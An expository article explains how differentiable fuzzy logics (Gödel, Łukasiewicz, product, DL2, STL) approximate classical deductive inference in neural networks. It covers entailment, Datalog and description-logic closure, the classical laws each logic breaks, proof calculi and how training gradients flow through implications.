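# Deductive reasoning inside neural networks: how far differentiable logic can reproduce classical inference

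## What deductive inference requires of a network

Deductive inference derives statements that must be true whenever a given set of statements is true. Programs called symbolic reasoners have done this for decades by storing statements as strings of symbols and deriving new strings by rules that logicians have proved correct. A neural network, by contrast, is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples or some other target. This training requires outputs that change gradually, but a classical statement is either true or false. Differentiable logic therefore replaces the two truth values with real numbers, usually from 0 to 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic functions. Engineers can then train a network through logical formulas, or build one that runs the inference itself.

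Neural networks are appealing as reasoners partly for practical reasons. Symbolic reasoners scale poorly on large ontologies (formal vocabularies of a field such as medicine, with axioms that relate the terms) and cannot handle noisy or inconsistent ones, according to Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju (2023) in *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners*. A trained network might tolerate errors in the data and run faster, according to *Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem*. But logic has an exact standard for deduction, and a fast, error-tolerant system that outputs plausible statements may not meet it.

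### Entailment

A knowledge base is the set of facts and general statements from which someone wants to draw conclusions. Here is a small one about a family:

- parent(Ann, Bob)
- parent(Bob, Cleo)
- parent(x, y) → ancestor(x, y)
- ancestor(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y) → ancestor(x, y)

The first two lines are facts: Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Cleo. The other two are general rules: parents are ancestors, and a parent's ancestor is an ancestor. Both are Horn rules, meaning each has one conclusion and a conjunction (∧, "and") of positive conditions. Horn rules with variables but without function symbols make up Datalog, a language from database research. A function symbol would allow terms like mother(mother(Ann)), and therefore unlimited new objects.

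An interpretation fixes what the symbols mean. Sergot (2005), in *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, builds one by choosing a domain of objects, then specifying which object each name denotes, and then which objects stand in which relations. An interpretation that makes every statement in the knowledge base true is a logical model of it. (Logicians just say "model", but that word also means a neural network.) The knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every logical model of the knowledge base. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this definition to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936.

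A conclusion must hold in every logical model of the knowledge base, because any single model also contains truths that the knowledge base leaves open. In a domain of just Ann, Bob and Cleo, where "parent" holds only of the two stated pairs, the fourth line makes every ancestor of Ann an ancestor of Bob, and every ancestor of Bob an ancestor of Cleo. Cleo's descendants therefore have four options: nobody, Cleo alone, Bob and Cleo, or all three people. The same reasoning leaves three options for Bob and two for Ann, so 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 readings of "ancestor" satisfy both rules. Cleo is her own ancestor in 18 of them. Only three ancestor facts are true in all 24: ancestor(Ann, Bob), ancestor(Bob, Cleo) and ancestor(Ann, Cleo).

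This matters for any network trained to make a set of formulas true. At best, such training finds one logical model, and the network may then output "true" for ancestor(Cleo, Cleo) while satisfying every formula. Sampling many logical models and taking a majority vote would not help, because a statement that does not follow from the formulas can still be true in most of them, here 18 of 24.

A reasoner's "no" means that a statement does not follow from the premises, and such a statement need not be false. Norrish, in *Logic and (In)Computability*, gives the example "everything stands in relation R to itself". Some interpretations make it true and others false, so neither it nor its negation is true in all of them. Likewise, the family knowledge base entails neither ancestor(Cleo, Ann) nor its negation.

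### Computing the closure

Domains can have any size, so no program can check every interpretation. For Horn rules, a program can instead use the immediate-consequence operator, a function that takes a set of facts and adds every fact derivable from it in one round of rule application. Here, the operator starts with the two parent facts.

- Round 1: the third line applies twice and yields ancestor(Ann, Bob) and ancestor(Bob, Cleo). The fourth line has nothing to work on yet, because no ancestor facts existed when the round began.
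- Round 2: the fourth line combines ancestor(Ann, Bob) with parent(Bob, Cleo) and yields ancestor(Ann, Cleo).
- Round 3: Cleo has no recorded children, so nothing new appears and the procedure stops.

The five facts now in the set are the closure. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved, in a theorem that Sergot presents, that this procedure always arrives at the smallest logical model of a set of Horn rules and facts. That model contains exactly the variable-free facts that the knowledge base entails, so we can test whether such a fact is entailed by checking this one model instead of every model.

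The shortcut works only for positive facts, and only when the rules are Horn. The smallest logical model makes ancestor(Cleo, Ann) false, but the knowledge base does not entail the negation of that fact. A knowledge base that consists of the non-Horn clause "a or b" has two minimal logical models, one with only a true and one with only b true, and it entails neither a nor b.

A conclusion's derivation depth is the number of successive rule applications it needs. The depth is 1 for ancestor(Ann, Bob), 2 for ancestor(Ann, Cleo), and *n* for two people connected by a chain of *n* parent links. But depth also depends on how the rules are written. If ancestor(x, z) ∧ ancestor(z, y) → ancestor(x, y) replaces the fourth line, the closure stays the same, but a chain of eight links takes four rounds instead of eight, because each round can double the distance covered. Accuracy "at depth 8" is therefore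 hard to interpret unless the experiment's rule set is also reported.

A procedure is sound if it derives only entailed statements, and complete if it derives all of them. Soundness means that "there aren't too many deductions" and completeness that there are enough (*Classical Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Computing the closure is sound and complete for Datalog facts.

### Classes and relations

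Ontologies mostly use description logics, which are fragments of first-order logic made for statements about classes and relations. A second example:

- Cat ⊑ Mammal
- Mammal ⊑ ∃hasPart.Heart
- ∃hasPart.Heart ⊑ HeartedAnimal

The sign ⊑ means that every member of the class on the left belongs to the class on the right, and ∃hasPart.Heart is the class of things that have a heart as a part. So every cat is a mammal, every mammal has a heart as a part, and anything that has a heart as a part is a hearted animal. Ontology engineers collect general axioms like these in a "TBox" and put facts about individuals, such as Cat(Tom) or hasPart(Tom, h1), in a separate "ABox". The split matters in experiments because a network may handle new facts under familiar axioms but fail when the axioms also change.

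An interpretation assigns a set of objects to each class, a set of pairs to each relation and one object to each individual name. The knowledge base entails Cat ⊑ HeartedAnimal if the set for Cat lies inside the set for HeartedAnimal in every logical model. Here it does, since each axiom places one set inside the next.

The example uses only EL, a small description logic whose class expressions use only "and", "has some" and the class of everything, written ⊤. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) gives an algorithm for EL and some of its extensions. For each class, the algorithm keeps a set S of the classes known to contain it, and for each relation, a set R of pairs of classes. At the start, S(Cat) contains only Cat and ⊤. The first axiom adds Mammal to S(Cat), which allows the second axiom to add the pair (Cat, Heart) to R(hasPart). Heart is in S(Heart) from the start,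 so the third axiom then adds HeartedAnimal to S(Cat), completing the derivation.

If the knowledge base also contains Cat(Tom), then HeartedAnimal(Tom) follows, even though Tom's heart has no name. Unlike plain Datalog, EL can assert that an unnamed object exists. But with an axiom such as "every person has some parent who is a person", a procedure that created a new individual for each missing parent would never stop. The algorithm of Baader and colleagues avoids this by recording the pair (Person, Person) only once.

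Their completeness proof constructs a counterexample. If the algorithm halts without placing B in S(A), the sets S and R define a logical model in which some A is not a B. For Mammal ⊑ Cat, that logical model contains a mammal that has a heart but is not a cat. Description-logic systems usually offer sound and complete reasoning, according to *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016), so a network that is unsound or incomplete lacks a guarantee that existing tools usually provide.

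### How hard inference is

The cost of exact inference rises steeply with what the language can express.

| Logic | What it allows | Worst-case cost of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Horn rules without variables | "if a and b, then c" | Linear time |
| Datalog | Horn rules with variables | Polynomial in the number of facts for fixed rules; EXPTIME-complete if the rules vary too |
| EL with general axioms | "and", "has some" | Polynomial time |
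| ALC with general axioms | EL plus "not", "or", "has only" | EXPTIME-complete |
| SROIQ | ALC plus counting, inverse relations, chains of relations and more | N2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full first-order logic | Any relations, functions and quantifiers | Undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest among those that a computer can solve in time exponential in the size of the input. N2EXPTIME contains the problems that can be solved in doubly exponential time by a machine that can also guess. The Horn and Datalog rows come from Krötzsch (2016), *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, and the EL and ALC rows come from Baader and colleagues. Baader and colleagues also show that adding just "or" to EL, or just "at least two", takes inference from tractable to EXPTIME-complete.

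SROIQ is the logic behind OWL 2 DL, a web standard for ontologies. The second exponential in its worst-case complexity comes from chains of relations ("a parent's brother is an uncle"). In a mailing-list post, Krötzsch (2011) judged it small in practice, because complex chains were rare in the ontologies of the time. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is valid, meaning true in all interpretations. A program can still list the valid sentences, so it will eventually confirm any valid sentence, but it may run forever on one that is not valid. The same limits apply to what any trained network can compute exactly.

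### One statement or all of them

*Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem* distinguishes two forms of the task. In classification, the network receives a knowledge base and a statement, such as ancestor(Ann, Cleo), and outputs yes or no depending on whether the knowledge base entails the statement. In generation, it receives only the knowledge base and outputs everything that follows from it. If infinitely many statements follow, the designer has to impose a bound, for example on the length of formulas.

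A generator can answer any yes-or-no question by looking up the statement in its output. Using a classifier to generate conclusions takes one run per candidate statement. The family example has 18 candidates, two relations times nine ordered pairs of people. With a thousand people there would be two million, and an ontology with 100,000 class names has about ten billion possible statements of the form A ⊑ B.

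Yes-or-no accuracy can also overstate how well a network infers. A network that accepts the two stated parent facts and rejects everything else is right on 15 of the 18 candidates, or 83%, without inferring anything. Readers therefore need to know how the experimenters chose the test statements.

### Checks for a neural reasoner

The definitions translate into five checks, and for decidable logics a symbolic reasoner can supply the correct answers.

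1. No false conclusions. Precision, the share of the network's conclusions that the knowledge base entails, must be 1. The test should include statements that are plausible but do not follow. If someone deletes the fourth line of the family example, ancestor(Ann, Cleo) has to disappear from the output, however natural it sounds to anyone who knows what the words mean.

2. No missing conclusions. Recall, the share of entailed statements that the network derives, must also be 1. The fact-repeating network above has perfect precision and a recall of 2 out of 5. Counting only statements that are not already in the knowledge base, its recall is zero, which is the more honest figure.

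3. Indifference to renaming. Replace Ann by c17, "parent" by r1 and so on throughout, and the conclusions must be the old ones with the same replacements made. Symbolic algorithms have this property automatically. A network that has learned a separate vector for each name does not, because a name it never met in training has no vector. Of the twelve systems that *Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem* compares, seven generate consequences and one transfers to new names; none does both. The order of the statements must not matter either, since a knowledge base is a set.

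4. Stability when irrelevant premises arrive. Extra premises can only rule out logical models, so whatever was true in all of them remains true in those that are left. Add parent(Dan, Eve) and a hundred more facts about strangers: the five original conclusions must survive, and nothing new about Ann, Bob or Cleo may appear. Reasoners that treat silence as falsehood break this on purpose. From the rule "p if not q", Sergot derives p when nothing else is known and loses it as soon as q is added. Contradictions are the awkward case. A contradictory knowledge base has no logical model at all, so by the definition it entails every statement. Few people who want a noise-tolerant network want that behaviour, and they should say openly that they are departing from classical inference there.

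5. Correctness at depths beyond training. A network trained on family lines of up to three links should also be right on lines of ten. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, show why this can fail however good the training data are. They study a class of graph neural networks, which pass numbers along the edges of a graph, and prove that one pass of any such network produces the same facts as one round of some Datalog program. The rules of that program may span several links, but only a fixed number. A single pass therefore cannot express reachability, and "ancestor" is reachability along parent links. In the test itself, short chains need padding with irrelevant facts until they match the long ones in size. Otherwise a failure at ten links may come from the larger input and have nothing to do with depth.

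## Truth functions for logical connectives and the laws they break

Fuzzy logic defines "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" as arithmetic operations on fuzzy truth values, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that represent degrees of truth. The value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts, so fuzzy logic cannot give equal values to every pair of classically equivalent statements. Equivalent statements always have equal probabilities, but the probability of "p and q" depends on how p and q are correlated as well as on their separate probabilities.

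### Three versions of the connectives

A t-norm is a function that stands in for "and". van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, define it as any function T that maps two numbers in [0,1] to a third and meets four conditions:

- T(a, b) = T(b, a).
- T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c), so brackets do not matter (associativity).
- Raising a or b never lowers T(a, b).
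- T(1, a) = a.

These conditions fix the classical truth table for "and". The last one gives T(1, 1) = 1 and T(1, 0) = 0, and T(0, 0) cannot exceed T(1, 0), so it is also 0. "And" can therefore depart from classical logic only when some values lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | not a | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
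| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b / a |

Łukasiewicz "and" adds up shortfalls, so if two statements are each 0.1 short of full truth, their conjunction is 0.2 short. For all three logics, the if-then column defines the value of "if a then b" as the largest c for which T(a, c) ≤ b, where T is that logic's "and". A rule therefore has value 1 exactly when its conclusion is at least as true as its condition.

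Papers define "not" differently. The table defines "not a" as "if a then false", following Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. In Gödel and product logic, this makes "not a" 1 when a is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise, so a statement with value 0.01 has a negation with value 0. Van Krieken and colleagues use 1 − a throughout. They also study a second kind of if-then, computed as "not a or b", which is max(1 − a, b) for Gödel and 1 − a + a × b for product. Two papers can therefore report different results for "product logic" even though both use the name correctly.

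Setting p = 0.5 shows how the three logics differ. In classical logic, "p and p" has the same value as p, and "p or not p" is always true.

| Logic | p and p | p or not p, with 1 − p | p or not p, with the test for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 1 | does not apply |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Gödel logic keeps the law that "p and p" equals p but breaks the law that "p or not p" is always true. Łukasiewicz logic does the reverse, and product logic breaks both. Listing an axiom twice does not change what a knowledge base entails, but if training maximises the conjunction of all axioms, the duplicate changes the training objective under the Łukasiewicz and product t-norms because they break the first law.

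### Why no choice of functions keeps every law

No t-norm and negation can together satisfy all three of these classical laws on the whole interval [0, 1]: "p and p" equals p (idempotence), "p and not p" equals 0 (non-contradiction), and "not not p" equals p (double negation).

An idempotent t-norm must be the minimum. A t-norm T never decreases when one of its inputs increases, so if a ≤ b, then T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1). Idempotence gives T(a, a) = a, and every t-norm satisfies T(a, 1) = a. Hence T(a, b) = a, the smaller of the two inputs.

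Adding non-contradiction, which requires min(a, not a) = 0, leaves only the truth values 0 and 1. If a is above 0, "not a" must be 0, so "not not a" is "not 0", which is 1. Double negation requires "not not a" to equal a, so a = 1.

Each logic in the table breaks at least one of the three laws. Gödel logic breaks double negation, or non-contradiction if the designer replaces its negation with 1 − a. Łukasiewicz logic breaks idempotence. Product logic breaks idempotence and one of the other two laws, depending on the negation.

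With minimum for "and", maximum for "or" and 1 − a for "not", we can round the values of the atomic statements and evaluate a formula classically, or evaluate it first and round afterwards, and get the same result as long as no atomic value is exactly 0.5. This works because the minimum of two values is above 0.5 exactly when both are, the maximum exactly when at least one is, and 1 − a exactly when a is below 0.5. The other two t-norms lack this property. For example, 0.7 "and" 0.7 is 0.4 for Łukasiewicz and 0.49 for product, which both round to 0, while rounding first gives 1.

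If a network gives every variable-free formula in a knowledge base a value above 0.5 under these connectives, with "if a then b" computed as "not a or b", then rounding its outputs yields an ordinary logical model. Every variable-free statement that the formulas entail therefore also has a value above 0.5. However, the model may also make statements true that the formulas do not entail, such as Cleo being her own ancestor in most readings of the family example.

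### Rewarding partial progress

The minimum can hide progress during training. If two statements have value 0.2 and one rises to 0.9, their conjunction stays at 0.2, so a learning algorithm that receives only the conjunction's value gets no sign of the improvement. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied this problem for robots whose tasks are formulas of signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements such as "always return to region A within four seconds". The reward is the formula's real-valued score, which is positive if the robot's motion satisfies the formula and negative if not. Varnai and Dimarogonas call a conjunction shadow-lifting if, when all the conjuncts have the same nonzero score, a small rise in any one of them raises the conjunction's score.

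Shadow-lifting, idempotence and associativity cannot all hold for a smooth, symmetric conjunction. Suppose three conjuncts each score 1. If all three scores rise by a small ε, idempotence requires the conjunction to rise by ε, and by symmetry each conjunct contributes about ε/3. Raising one score therefore adds about ε/3, and raising two adds about 2ε/3. But associativity allows any bracketing, and idempotence reduces both "(1 and 1) and (1+ε)" and "1 and ((1+ε) and (1+ε))" to "1 and (1+ε)". Raising one score would then have the same effect as raising two, which contradicts the first calculation.

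The minimum lacks shadow-lifting, and the product t-norm lacks idempotence. Łukasiewicz "and" lacks both. It gives 0 for 0.4 "and" 0.4, where idempotence requires 0.4, and it still gives 0 when one input rises to 0.5, where shadow-lifting requires the result to increase.

DL2, a logic that Fischer and colleagues designed for training networks to meet specifications, breaks idempotence, the law that "A and A" is equivalent to A. It gives each statement a penalty that is 0 when the statement is true and grows with the size of the violation. The statement x ≤ 3 has penalty max(x − 3, 0), which is 2 when x is 5. "And" adds penalties, so stating the same requirement twice doubles the penalty. "Or" multiplies them, which correctly gives 0 if either part is true but can also give a disjunction a larger penalty than either of its parts. For example, two statements with penalties 2 and 3 have a disjunction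 with penalty 6.

DL2 also lacks a general "not". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) traces this restriction to DL2's range of values. All true formulas have penalty 0, so the penalty doesn't measure how far a true formula is from being false. DL2 applies negation only to comparisons, turning "not x ≤ 3" into "x > 3". Its "and" adds penalties, which is the product t-norm on a logarithmic scale: if a = e^(−p) and b = e^(−q), then a × b = e^(−(p+q)). On that scale the truth value 0 would be an infinite penalty, which DL2 does not have, so it has no constant for "false" from which to define negation.

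The conjunction that Varnai and Dimarogonas propose for STL is idempotent and satisfies shadow-lifting, but it is not associative. When the smallest score m is positive, the conjunction is a weighted average of the scores, in which a score s has weight exp(−ν(s − m)/m) and the parameter ν controls how strongly the smallest score dominates. A similar formula keeps the result negative when m is negative, and the result is 0 when m is 0. The sign therefore matches the classical truth value of the conjunction except when m is 0.

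The size of the score, however, depends on how the conjuncts are bracketed. With ν = 3, the value used in Varnai and Dimarogonas's simulations, if p scores 1 and q scores 2, then "(p and p) and q" scores 1.047 and "p and (p and q)" scores 1.022. This form of STL therefore needs a separate conjunction for each number of conjuncts, with no brackets inside. The conjunction's score can also fall when a conjunct's score rises. If p scores −1 and q rises from −0.5 to 1, changing from false to true, the conjunction drops from −0.93 to −1.00. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any conjunction meeting their full list of conditions, including scale invariance, must fall in this way for some scores.

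They tested the new conjunction on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions, with 25 runs per setting. It satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum did. With a controller guiding the search, both found a feasible solution in every run, but without one the new conjunction succeeded in only 60% of runs, compared with 84% for the minimum. One small task isn't enough to determine which conjunction trains better, but the lower success rate without guidance shows that shadow-lifting has a drawback even in learning.

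Affeldt and colleagues compare these logics law by law, including STL in the limit as ν grows without bound, where conjunction becomes the minimum.

| Logic | "p and p" equals p | "not not p" equals p | Brackets do not matter | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | No (yes with 1 − a) | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product | No | No (yes with 1 − a) | Yes | Yes |
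| DL2 | No | No general "not" | Yes | Yes |
| STL | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| STL, ν → ∞ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Long chains of inference

Modus ponens infers "b" from "a" and "if a then b". Suppose the starting fact and every rule in a chain have value at least 0.9. By the definition of if-then, if a condition has value at least x and its rule has value at least 0.9, the conclusion has value at least T(x, 0.9), and in general no higher value is guaranteed. After n steps, the guaranteed value is 0.9 − 0.1n in Łukasiewicz logic (until that reaches 0), 0.9 to the power n + 1 in product logic, and 0.9 at any depth in Gödel logic.

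| Steps | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.9 |

These are worst cases, and a trained network may assign higher values. But a designer who accepts every statement above 0.5 is no longer guaranteed to get all entailed conclusions. The guarantee fails from the fourth step with the Łukasiewicz connectives and from the sixth with the product connectives. To guarantee a conclusion of 0.9 after ten steps, the fact and all ten rules need values of about 0.99 in either logic.

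The decay depends on how many premises and rule applications a proof uses, which can differ from its depth. In the family example, proving that someone is an ancestor across eight parent links takes eight facts and eight rule applications. If all of them have value 0.9, the product guarantee is 0.9^16, or 0.19. The alternative rule that joins two ancestor chains needs fewer rounds, but its shallower proof uses eight facts and fifteen rule applications, so the guarantee drops to 0.9^23, or 0.09.

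Gödel logic avoids the decay, but it gives a conclusion that rests on twenty equally doubtful rules the same truth value as one that rests on a single such rule. This suits someone who regards 0.9 as a noisy "true" and wants a long proof to preserve that value, but someone who regards it as a margin of error may prefer the errors to accumulate.

### Equivalent formulas with different values

In classical logic, "if p then q", "if not q then not p" and "not p or q" are equivalent because they are true in the same interpretations. Under the product connectives, with 1 − a for "not", their values can differ. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the first has value 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83, the second 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80, and the third 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.70. If training minimises a loss of 1 minus the truth value, the same rule incurs a loss of 0.17, 0.20 or 0.30 depending on which form is used.

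Łukasiewicz logic gives all three formulas the value 0.9, but it breaks another equivalence. When p, q and r are all 0.5, "p and (q or r)" has value 0.5, while "(p and q) or (p and r)" has value 0. Gödel logic preserves that equivalence, but "q and (p or not p)" can still differ from q. When q is 1 and p is 0.5, the formula has value 0.5.

Symbolic reasoners routinely rewrite formulas into a standard form, which does not affect their answers. In a fuzzy training system, the same rewriting changes the objective, so a published result is hard to reproduce unless the paper gives the exact formulas as well as the connectives. Choosing connectives that obey more laws does not guarantee better learning. In experiments by van Krieken and colleagues, the largest gains came from mixtures of operators that no longer satisfied the usual laws.

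### Proof systems for degrees of truth

So far the standard has been classical logic. Logicians who work on fuzzy logics would object that fuzzy logics are logics in their own right, with their own rules of proof, and that the failure of a classical law can reflect a consistent way of counting evidence.

In a sequent calculus, a sequent such as p, q ⊢ r has premises on the left and a conclusion on the right. In product logic it holds if the product of the premises' values is at most the value of the conclusion. If p = 0.5, then p, p ⊢ "p and p" holds because both sides are 0.25, but p ⊢ "p and p" fails because 0.5 exceeds 0.25. A proof in product logic may therefore use a premise twice only if it appears twice on the left. Contraction, the rule that would merge the two copies, belongs to the calculus for Gödel logic but not to those for Łukasiewicz and product logic.

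All three calculi contain weakening, the rule that allows extra premises. Adding a premise cannot raise the combined value of the premises, so a sequent that held before still holds. Stability under irrelevant premises, one of the five checks for a neural reasoner, therefore still holds with degrees of truth, at least in the logic itself.

Affeldt and colleagues put this theory into the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a formal proof. They proved that the existing calculi for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic are sound, which took about 2,400 of the project's 9,400 lines. They also designed calculi for DL2 and the limiting form of STL and proved them sound. These are hypersequent calculi, which work with lists of sequents and guarantee that at least one in each list holds. Such lists make it possible to derive "if p then q, or if q then p", which is valid here because any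 two numbers are comparable.

The new calculus for DL2 covers a revised logic, in which Affeldt and colleagues added an if-then and left out the "or" that multiplies penalties. The calculus for limiting STL omits negation because the standard negation rules are unsound for that logic. For both calculi, the researchers proved only what they call weak completeness, meaning that the calculus can derive a list of basic algebraic laws. It remains open whether either calculus can derive everything that is valid. Ordinary STL has no such calculus because its conjunction is not associative.

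Affeldt and colleagues also found mistakes in earlier papers. Ślusarz and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, had converted comparisons between real numbers into fuzzy truth values with a formula that they assumed, without proof, would stay between 0 and 1. It sometimes gave values outside that interval, which matters in practice because the laws of a t-norm apply only to inputs within it. Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof that their conjunction is shadow-lifting covered only one of two non-trivial cases. Affeldt and colleagues supplied the missing part, and the theorem stands. They left open whether the same formulas are true in fuzzy logics extended with numerical comparisons as in classical logic.

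### Completeness and classical conclusions

Badia, Fagin and Noguera (2022) note in *New foundations of reasoning via real-valued first-order logics* that real-valued logics usually define consequence as the preservation of full truth, so if the premises have value 1, the conclusion does too. This definition is of limited use for a network whose outputs rarely reach 1. Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020) therefore built a proof system for statements about intermediate values in *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*.

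Their sentences list some formulas and the set of value combinations those formulas may take. Sets of combinations are necessary because giving each formula its own range loses information. If "A or B" has value 0.5 in Gödel logic, then A and B each lie between 0 and 0.5, but those ranges would also allow both to be 0.3, which contradicts the premise.

The system has one axiom, that every value lies in [0,1], and six inference rules. Five rules only handle the sets, by reordering the formulas, adding new ones with no restriction, intersecting two sets, dropping formulas, or enlarging a set. The remaining rule deletes every combination of values that violates the truth function of a connective.

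For example, in one step of the Łukasiewicz chain, A and "if A then B" start with values in [0.9, 1], and B can take any value. Removing every combination in which the rule's value differs from min(1, 1 − a + b), where a and b are the values of A and B, leaves only those with b at least 0.8. Ignoring the values of the other two formulas then gives the range [0.8, 1] for B, the bound from the table.

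Fagin and colleagues prove this system sound and complete for any choice of truth functions, and Badia and colleagues extend the result to first-order logic. The drawback of this generality is that the deletion rule requires most of the computation. Even deciding whether any combination remains after deletion is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic with values in rational intervals, Fagin and colleagues also give an algorithm that splits the problem into cases and solves each by linear programming. It runs in polynomial time if the number of sentences, intervals and subformulas stays below a fixed limit, and in exponential time otherwise.

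In Logical Neural Networks, each neuron computes a connective of a weighted real-valued logic. One possible weighted "and" is max(0, 1 − w₁(1 − a) − w₂(1 − b)), where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. This logic has a proof system that is sound and complete for the weighted connectives, but not necessarily for the classical ones. If w₁ is 0.5, a is false and b is true, this "and" has value 0.5, whereas the classical value is 0. Unless training constrains the weights, the connectives may therefore disagree with the classical truth tables even when every input is simply true or false.

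A Logical Neural Network stores a lower and an upper bound on the truth value of each formula. The theorem does not imply that passing such bounds from neuron to neuron finds the tightest ones. For example, suppose that "if A then C" and "if not A then C" both have value exactly 1 in Łukasiewicz logic, and that nothing is known about A.

- Bounds passed through one connective at a time give nothing. The first rule makes C at least as true as A, whose lower bound is 0, and the second makes C at least as true as "not A", whose lower bound is also 0.
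- The complete system considers both rules together. C is at least a and at least 1 − a, so its value is at least 0.5.
- Classical logic concludes that C is true, since A is either true or false.

The complete system gives the correct result for Łukasiewicz logic, where "if A then C" and "if not A then C" both have value 1 when A and C are 0.5. The guarantee on C is weaker in Gödel and product logic, where "not A" is 1 if A is 0 and 0 otherwise. There, both rules have value 1 even when A and C are 0.01. Reasoning by cases therefore fails in all three logics even when every premise is fully true.

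If all facts and Horn rules have value exactly 1, each application of a rule gives its conclusion value 1, so every fact in the closure has value 1, however deep its derivation. These logics also cannot produce a classically invalid conclusion from premises with value 1, because their possible assignments include the classical ones, which use only 0 and 1. For premises with value 1, they are therefore sound by classical standards and complete for Datalog facts, but incomplete once the knowledge base uses "or" and "not" freely, as ALC does.

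The sentences of Fagin and colleagues can also require each atomic statement to take the value 0 or 1. With that requirement, reasoning by cases works again and entailment becomes classical, but the computational difficulty of classical logic also returns. The proof that the deletion rule is NP-hard uses this restriction to encode the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of "or" conditions.

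## Training through formulas: gradients, implications and quantifiers

A learning algorithm changes a network by following derivatives, so the slope of a truth function matters to training as much as its value. Two versions of "if-then" can agree on every true-or-false input and still have gradients that change a network in opposite directions.

In a differentiable logic, a formula's truth value is a function of the network's parameters. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) explains that the gradient of this function can guide training towards parameters for which the formula holds. Van Krieken and colleagues define the loss as the negative sum of the truth values of all formulas. The chain rule gives the derivative of this loss with respect to the truth value of each atomic statement, such as "object 1 is a chair", and then with respect to the parameters that determine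 that value.

In their example, the knowledge base contains one rule, that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests, and a network has described a picture of two objects. Under the product connectives the rule has truth value 0.61. Four of its derivatives are:

| Statement | Current value | Derivative of the rule's truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Object 2 is a cushion | 0.5 | +0.77 |
| Object 2 is an armrest | 0.1 | +0.43 |
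| Object 1 is a chair | 0.9 | −0.43 |
| Object 2 is part of object 1 | 0.95 | −0.40 |

A training step therefore raises the value of "cushion" most, although nobody has labelled object 2. A symbolic reasoner that accepted both premises would conclude only "cushion or armrest". Gradient descent favours the alternative that already has the higher value, and it also lowers the values of the premises, which deduction never does.

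### Which side of the rule changes

Suppose an object has value a for "raven" and c for "black", and the rule is "ravens are black". If a is high and c is low, training can make the rule truer by raising c, which corresponds to modus ponens, or by lowering a, which corresponds to modus tollens (inferring that the condition is false because the conclusion is). The table shows how strongly training pushes c up and a down for two objects. Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz are the if-then functions of the three logics introduced earlier, with Goguen belonging to product logic. Kleene-Dienes is "not a or c" in Gödel logic, and Reichenbach is the same formula in product logic.

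| Implication | Truth value | Raven 0.9, black 0.3: raise black / lower raven | Raven 0.6, black 0.2: raise black / lower raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c / a | 1.11 / 0.37 | 1.67 / 0.56 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + a × c | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.8 |

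Whenever a + c is below 1, as it is for the object on the right, Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach lower the condition more strongly than they raise the conclusion. Łukasiewicz changes both equally. Goguen always changes the conclusion more strongly, and Gödel changes only the conclusion. Goguen and Gödel behave oddly when the network assigns low truth values to both "raven" and "black". With a = 0.1 and c = 0, Gödel still raises "black" with slope 1, and Goguen does so with slope 10.

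A network can better satisfy the rule "all ravens are black" by lowering the truth value it assigns to "raven". This is usually the right correction, because most objects are neither ravens nor black. But the network can also make the rule fully true by outputting 0 for "raven" on every image, since the rule is true in classical logic too when there are no ravens. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) opens with a parable about this problem, in which a network reports a white raven and its supervisors, who know that ravens are black, answer that the bird is not a raven.

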